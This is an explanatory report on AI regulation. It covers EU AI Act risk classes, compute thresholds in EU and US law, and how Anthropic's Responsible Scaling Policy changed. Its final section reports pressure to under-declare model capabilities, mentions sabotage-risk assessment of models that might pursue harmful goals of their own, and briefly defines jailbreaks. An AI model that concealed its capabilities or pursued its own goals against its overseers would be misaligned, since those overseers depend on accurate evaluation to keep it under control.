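Suppose a company sells a chatbot that interviews job applicants, scores their answers and recommends the top scorers to a recruiter. It is an AI system because it infers the scores from the answers. The Act's bans don't cover it, and it isn't part of a regulated product. But Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the chatbot is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

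The chatbot would still be high-risk if the recruiter made the final decision, because the European Commission looks at a system's purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. Scoring people goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and recommending particular applicants goes beyond preparation. The profiling rule would block an exemption anyway, since the chatbot uses personal data to judge how well someone would do a job. The European Commission's online help desk reaches the same conclusion about a similar tool that recommends candidates to employers and vacancies to jobseekers.

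Small changes to the product would change its class, as these likely outcomes show:

| What the chatbot does | Class | Must tell users it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Infers applicants' emotions from their voices | Probably prohibited | Not applicable |
| Scores applicants and recommends ten | High-risk | Yes |
| Finds incomplete applications and returns them | Exempt from high-risk, with documentation and registration | Yes |
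| Answers customers' questions about opening hours | No risk-based duties | Yes |

Splitting the product in two would not lower its risk class. If one module interviews applicants and another ranks them, the Commission's draft treats them as a single system. It treats AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose the same way.

The answer is less obvious if the recruiter uses a general-purpose chatbot. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment in their marketing. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment and an employer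 adapts the chatbot for it anyway, the employer can take on the provider's duties.

Many of these distinctions depend on how much a system influences a decision, a dimension that runs from a tool that renames files to one that rejects applicants without human involvement. The Act sets a threshold on this dimension with the phrase "materially influencing", but no measurement shows where a particular chatbot falls.

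### Why the pyramid misdescribes the law

The Commission's website illustrates the Act with a pyramid of four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The picture suggests that each system belongs to one level and that duties increase towards the top. Gil Gasiola argues that the law works differently and replaces the pyramid with a series of yes-or-no questions, simplified here:

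| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the practice on the prohibited list? | Go to 2 | Go to 4 |
| 2. Does an exception apply? | Go to 3 | Prohibited |
| 3. Does the exception accept an excessive risk because of a greater benefit? | High-risk | Go to 4 |
| 4. Is the system a regulated product or safety component that needs outside assessment? | High-risk | Go to 5 |
| 5. Is its use in Annex III? | Go to 6 | Minimal-risk |
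| 6. Does it pose a significant risk? | High-risk | Non-high-risk |

At question 6, providers apply the Article 6(3) exemption, and profiling always makes the answer "yes".

The table has no "limited risk" outcome because transparency duties apply to any system that meets their conditions, whatever its risk class. The recruitment chatbot, for example, has to satisfy both the high-risk rules and the disclosure rule. Each of the three lawful classes can come with or without transparency duties, which gives six combinations, but the pyramid has room for only three. Transparency works more like a profile than a level, because each duty applies or doesn't apply separately.

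The pyramid also omits the non-high-risk class. The provider of a chatbot that only returns incomplete applications has lighter duties than the provider of one that scores people, but must still document and register the system. Providers of minimal-risk systems don't have to do either.

Question 3 addresses a gap in the Act, which does not explain how to classify a system that is exempt from a ban through an exception. Gil Gasiola separates two kinds of exception. Emotion recognition for safety at work remains very risky, but the law allows it for its benefits, so he puts it directly into the high-risk class. The ban on predicting crimes covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that uses other evidence may not pose an excessive risk, so it continues to question 4. The Act does not include this solution, but that may matter less than it seems because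 Annex III already lists emotion recognition and remote biometric identification, two of the main practices with such exceptions.

The name of the pyramid's bottom class, "minimal risk", is also misleading, because the class contains every system the Act's lists leave out, whether or not anyone has found it nearly harmless. A health app that doesn't count as a medical device could give dangerous advice and still be in this class. Gil Gasiola calls this a significant loophole, because the Act has no procedure for moving an individual dangerous system into a higher class.

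### How consistently people apply the categories

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used by companies. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The reviewers worked from a draft of the law, before legislators had agreed on the final exemptions, so the unclear share may differ today. They also did not measure whether a second team would have made the same choices.

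Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, did measure agreement, but on news reports about AI incidents instead of on products. Two experts labelled each of 2,285 incidents with one of the pyramid's four risk levels, its subject area and its cause. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. This statistic comes from the same Jacob Cohen who calculated the cost of splitting a scale, and it corrects for agreement by luck:

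kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 40% of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 84%. That is a good result, but it covers all the labels together, and the experts may have agreed less often about risk levels. They also started from labels suggested by a language model, which could have pushed them towards the same answer.

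Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of language models on classifying AI incidents, two of them with extra training on experts' labels. The models matched the experts' risk level in only 50% to 54% of incidents, compared with 91% to 94% for the simpler question of whether the problem arose before or after a system's release. Extra training raised one model's accuracy on risk levels from 51% to 54% but lowered another's from 53% to 51%. The researchers then used the best of the five to label all 54,386 incidents in their collection. If its error rate stayed the same, about 25,000 of those risk levels would differ from an expert's.

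These results are weak evidence of how well a lawyer would classify a product, because a news report describes what happened, while classification under the Act depends on what the provider intended. If a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot to steal someone's savings, the harm is severe, but the chatbot's purpose may not be on any list. The labels also include "limited risk", which overlaps with the other levels, so even a careful classifier could sometimes defend two answers. A better study would give several lawyers the same product documents and report how often they agree on each question in Gil Gasiola's diagram. Regulators could then see whether disputes come from the Annex III wording or from the exemptions.

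Unclear categories are expensive because a provider has to risk either complying needlessly or breaking the law. Suppose needless compliance costs €200,000, and wrongly skipping compliance would cost €1.8 million more than complying. By the earlier cut-off formula, the provider should follow the high-risk rules if the chance that they apply is above 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 10%. A provider that expects weak enforcement would set a much higher cut-off, so two companies with identical products might behave differently even if they agree about the law.

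### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not bind the courts.

The draft resolves some disputes. Providers can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a system into parts. A tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt, but one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" performs more than a narrow procedural task.

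Other cases remain hard to classify, such as a chatbot that summarises each applicant's CV without giving a score or recommendation. The draft allows an exemption for supplementary information that supports a human decision, but not for an evaluation of the individual case. A summary has to leave things out, and a recruiter may reject an applicant because it omitted their best project. Under the general criteria alone, the chatbot could be either exempt or high-risk. The draft makes the classification of general-purpose chatbots more certain mainly by treating more of them as high-risk, unless providers rewrite their marketing. Repeating appliedAI's review under the new guidelines would show how many of the unclear 40% can now be classified.

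### The dispute over lists

Gil Gasiola cites critics, including the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who consider the lists too narrow to cover every system that threatens fundamental rights. Another objection is that the lists rest on little evidence about risk. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce and relied heavily on a public consultation. The Act now has criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but legislators never explained how those criteria led them to the original eight areas. The lists can also be too broad. A tool that only finds duplicate job applications is high-risk by default, and its provider must justify an exemption.

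Critics also complain that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. For example, an AI system might find 95 of every 100 tumours but make decisions nobody can explain, while a more transparent system finds 85. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act has no clear equivalent, although the Commission must consider benefits, among many other factors, when it adds a use to Annex III.

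Defenders of lists reply that a company can look up its product and know its duties in advance, and that the EU can change the lists when it learns more. The Commission reviews Annex III every year. It can add a use without new legislation if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if overall protection does not fall. New areas and new bans require the full legislative process, which the EU used in 2026 to add the ninth ban.

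Cabral is not persuaded, because he thinks the quick procedure is too limited to protect people from new uses, the full process may be too slow, and the lists give companies less certainty than they are supposed to. He would replace the lists with a general test of risk, built from criteria already in the Act.

The evidence supports part of each side's case. appliedAI's unclear cases show that lists can be hard to apply, but they don't show that a general test would be easier. Under a general test, companies would have to assess the risk of every system, including the many they can now classify by checking Annex III. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because the Commission can add a use only by showing that its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed, and nobody has measured those risks. Records of harm from listed and unlisted systems would make that comparison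 possible, and would also help under a general test.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
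| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a system complies if its provider follows the EU's official standards. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

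The transparency duties took effect on their original date. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidance on them only 13 days beforehand. The seller of the recruitment chatbot must therefore already tell applicants that they are talking to a machine, but it has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. Until then, regulators will have no enforcement record of how often providers misclassify their own systems.

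## Training-compute thresholds in law

Intended use is a poor way to classify a general-purpose model, because the same model can write poetry, sort job applications and look for flaws in software. The EU, California and New York instead classify these models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in both states. These thresholds are useful only if they identify the models that regulators need to examine.

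### Counting the operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

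Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the European cut-off, although the model competed with the leading models of its day.

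A second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the first method's estimate. An error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold.

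### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for these rules. Compute tends to rise with capability, and so with risk. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, while test results arrive only afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure, and it is less open to dispute than whether a model is dangerous.

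A compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because reaching it is expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model.

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. It would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would help decide which safeguards a model needs. Catching some harmless models is acceptable because the tests will clear them, but missing a dangerous model is worse because it may never be examined again.

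The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had taken up the 10^26 figure.

### The European presumption

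The AI Act bases its definition of systemic risk on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, counting later training as well as the main run. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

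The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties continue to apply. Such arguments could become more important as training compute grows, because a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 may be far behind the frontier, and its provider could use test results to show this.

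The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the cut-off, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there have access
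- the number of registered end-users

The Act gives no weights for its criteria and, apart from the threshold of 10,000 businesses, no cut-offs. The Commission therefore has to judge the criteria together, which makes the rule more flexible but harder for a provider to predict.

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts estimates of training compute based on either parameters and tokens or hardware use, within an error margin of 30%. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $18 million at the rental price above. A company could spend much less to train a model further in hacking, making it more dangerous, without becoming its provider.

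The 2026 amendments to the Act kept the 10^25 threshold, and the larger change that year was in enforcement. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models. It instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

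### The American cut-offs

California first tried a compute rule in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill's entry in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, shows that a state agency could have replaced the compute figure from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 cut-off.

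SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish a transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

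These limits were a compromise. A California Assembly analysis of the bill records that legislators raised the revenue condition from $100 million, excluded models below the compute cut-off and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The state's technology department will recommend updates each year, but only new legislation can change the cut-off. Lawmakers knew that it might become outdated, and the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need another law.

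New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting its revenue condition. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

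| Law | Model cut-off | Condition on the developer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, open to rebuttal | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

### How many models the rules will catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. The paper forecasts how much both counts will grow by the end of 2028.

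Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power available for AI. They used two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from past training runs. They gave the first three times the weight of the second, which yields 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, the largest model in their data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of all training compute. They assumed that such proportions would persist and drew models at random in each size range until the models had used up that range's share of the compute. They repeated this under varying assumptions.

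| Cut-off | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year, so a regulator that hires just enough staff for the first year's models will soon need more.

These are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover, because some models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the underlying database includes only notable models, so it misses some that exceed the lower cut-off. The forecast also relies on public estimates of compute and on past spending patterns, and recent evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on both.

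### Frontier models below the line

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that a fixed compute threshold would probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the parameter formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Llama was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. The example still supports her point, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

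Hooker also noted that developers can improve a model's results after training by letting it use tools or spend more computation on each answer. Reasoning models, which appeared a few months later, made this standard practice. This extra computation does not count as training, but the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with token budgets show how much it can affect results.

The strongest evidence for her view came in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites an Anthropic clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

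Vladimir Nesov, who replied in that thread, had estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. After Anthropic's statement, he halved his estimate of the hardware used. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit number format, in which these chips run at half their 8-bit speed. Together, these changes cut his estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25, which moves the models from above the American cut-off to below it. People with access to the developer's records may find compute hard to dispute, but outsiders' estimates can be wrong by enough to misclassify a model.

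Kaplan's statement implies that Anthropic could release one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a transparency report on it under California's SB 53. A developer that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations has duties under the law, but it must publish the report only for models that are themselves above that threshold. The European presumption applies at a tenth as much compute.

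Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 operations in training. If so, compute may still help to identify the strongest systems. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But he also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and a compute threshold doesn't measure that progress.

### What efficiency does to a fixed number

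Ho and colleagues, whose work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the compute. After *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ 6^*t*

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and chip prices stay the same:

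| Years later | Compute needed | Share of the European cut-off | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1,000% | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 167% | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 28% | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5% | $650,000 |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP to reach falls below the American threshold almost immediately, and below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk after about 15 months. Three years have passed since Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP today would be equivalent to one trained with about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023.

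The sixfold rate is an average over many benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall more slowly. If it fell only threefold a year, it would stay above the European cut-off for about two years. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the cut-off.

Efficiency gains also matter for international agreements that would restrict AI by monitoring large computing clusters. The opening post in the LessWrong thread describes Anthropic's figures as bad news for such plans, since dangerous models might soon need less compute than inspectors can track. Nesov, who is less pessimistic, guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have cut the requirement threefold. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, a run that costs about $140 million at the prices above and is hard to hide. Both views may be right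 at different times, because another year of sixfold gains would lower the requirement to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Changing the number or the measure

The simplest remedy is to revise the cut-off. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without amending the whole law, while California has to legislate. Both must first decide whether the cut-off should cover a fixed level of capability or only the largest models. To keep covering the same level of capability, it would have to fall sixfold a year. To keep covering only the largest models, it would have to rise with the size of training runs, which Kumar and Manning estimate grows four to five times a year. Starting from 10^26, the first approach gives a cut-off of about 5 × 10^23 after three years, and the second gives about 9 × 10^27, which is 20,000 times higher.

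The same disagreement affects the American debate over a federal law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed federal cut-off of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's statement four days later weakened the first claim, because many of Anthropic's recent models exceed the cut-off by less than a factor of ten. The second claim still holds, since a low cut-off covers more companies.

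Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that automatically adjusts to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. However, a model does not become less dangerous when a competitor trains a larger one. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

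Adding criteria can make a rule narrower or broader. California's revenue condition narrows its rule, because the fullest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. This protects small companies, but the rule still doesn't cover an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Annex XIII broadens the European rule by letting the Commission designate such a model on grounds other than compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, found compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but recommended combining it with others. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use more criteria, covering a company's valuation, capital, research spending, revenue, compute and staff, as well as a separate test of capability.

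Measuring capability directly would address Hooker's objection, but the results depend on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model, and they come too late to govern the training run itself. A cheap first test could still work alongside a low compute threshold. If the test cost $100,000, screening all 165 models in the median forecast for 10^25 would cost $16.5 million, only slightly more than one training run at that threshold. Models with worrying results could then get longer, more expensive tests.

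The remaining option is to regulate the developer. A company with billions in revenue would have the same duties whether its latest model took 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the rules could cover models that it uses only internally. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) moves in this direction by announcing recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and for independent checks during training, development and deployment. How to choose the companies is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists this choice among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

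A rule based on a developer's size would have kept Anthropic's efficient models covered by the law. Neither that rule nor either of the compute cut-offs would cover a small company that reproduced one of those models three years later for $650,000. Covering that company would require a test of the model's capabilities or a power to designate individual models, as the Commission has under Annex XIII.

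## Capability levels at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Some AI developers classify their own models by capability, under policies that they wrote and can change. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published its policy that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

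All three companies have since revised their levels. The hardest cases have been models that come close to a threshold without clearly crossing it, and each company has handled them differently.

### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't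 ready.

| Version | Date | Main change to the levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | ASLs describe both models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASLs describe safeguards only; capability thresholds become separate |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Arguments about risk replace lists of future safeguards; the pause commitment goes |
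| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the threshold for automated research |

In the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "ASL-3" could mean a kind of model or the protections around it. Version 2.0 kept only the second meaning, so the label now named a tier of protections rather than a type of model. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the change let the company match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of to broad categories of model. A model that was good at biology but poor at AI research could then get strict protections against weapons misuse without being an "ASL-3 model" in every respect.

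Version 2.0 also gave up some numerical precision. The 2023 policy had specified certain tests in advance and required a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that passed would still be well short of a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In one subject area, the tests hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and the company admitted that its methods couldn't predict buffers confidently. In October 2024, more than a year before version 3.0, Anthropic began to replace measurements with arguments by requiring staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

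Anthropic kept one easy test as a checkpoint. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that sufficient to rule out the threshold for autonomous AI research. The test is easy to run, and its result is hard to dispute when a model fails. Once models pass, it can no longer rule out the threshold, and the company needs better evidence of whether they have reached it.

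In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its research threshold in two. It also dropped its promise to define tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That reason concerns the relationship between different dangers, since a single scale of levels works best if skill at biology, hacking and research rises together, and a model can easily be far ahead in one of them. The changelog doesn't cover whether any single danger grows smoothly or in jumps.

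### ASL-3 and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that any model could do this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, recalls in a personal defence of it that Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

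The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pushed the company towards caution. Anthropic could release a model only if the model was sufficiently far from every threshold, or if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further check had confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter. It therefore could not release a model near a threshold without those safeguards.

Anthropic used the term "zone of ambiguity" for the situation in which its evidence could not establish whether the risk was low or high. By February 2026 its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could not use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either, since answering questions about biology is different from helping an amateur succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous,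 and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A company can stay in such a zone for a long time. Suppose a test has an error of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, and there is no other evidence. A model then has to score at least about 0.49 above or below the threshold before its developer can be 95% confident which side it is on. This leaves an uncertain band almost a full point wide. If each generation of models gains half a point, about two generations in a row will fall inside the band. With twice the error, about four will. Real biology tests probably leave more uncertainty than this, because repeating them doesn't correct for how much they differ from laboratory work.

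The ambiguity did not matter much for Anthropic's own decision. It was able to put the safeguards in place, and when an error in one direction could be catastrophic, it makes sense to act well before the evidence is conclusive. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for that. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to convince everyone else.

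The tier changed what people at Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like the policy, because the work needed many teams that had other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security half of ASL-3 was less clear. Some employees thought it meant that even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Others assumed a lower standard, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met without some of its most prominent new controls. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a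 jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

People at Anthropic generally understood the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The research institute RAND had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

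This discouraged honesty about borderline results. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund make the same point about incentives, and add that a company that avoids declaring a threshold crossed could mislead the public about the risk.

The earlier reasoning about cut-offs explains why this is so damaging. Mistakes close to a cut-off do little harm if the burden of the safeguards roughly equals their benefit there. But a possible pause of several years is a far greater burden than a new set of filters, and it would apply in full to a model just over the line and not at all to one just under it. The people who judge the evidence then have a strong reason to conclude that the model is just under it.

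The evidence doesn't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so the timing doesn't show that the decision about Opus 4.6 led to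 the removal.

### What version 3.0 gave up

Version 3.0 divided the policy into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding security measures into the second group, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also replaced the implied promise to pause with a commitment to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it grades itself against, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

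Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without its pause commitment. Breaking the old commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Keeping it would have been a credible signal of danger, because a company that gives up revenue over a danger probably believes the danger is real. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model.

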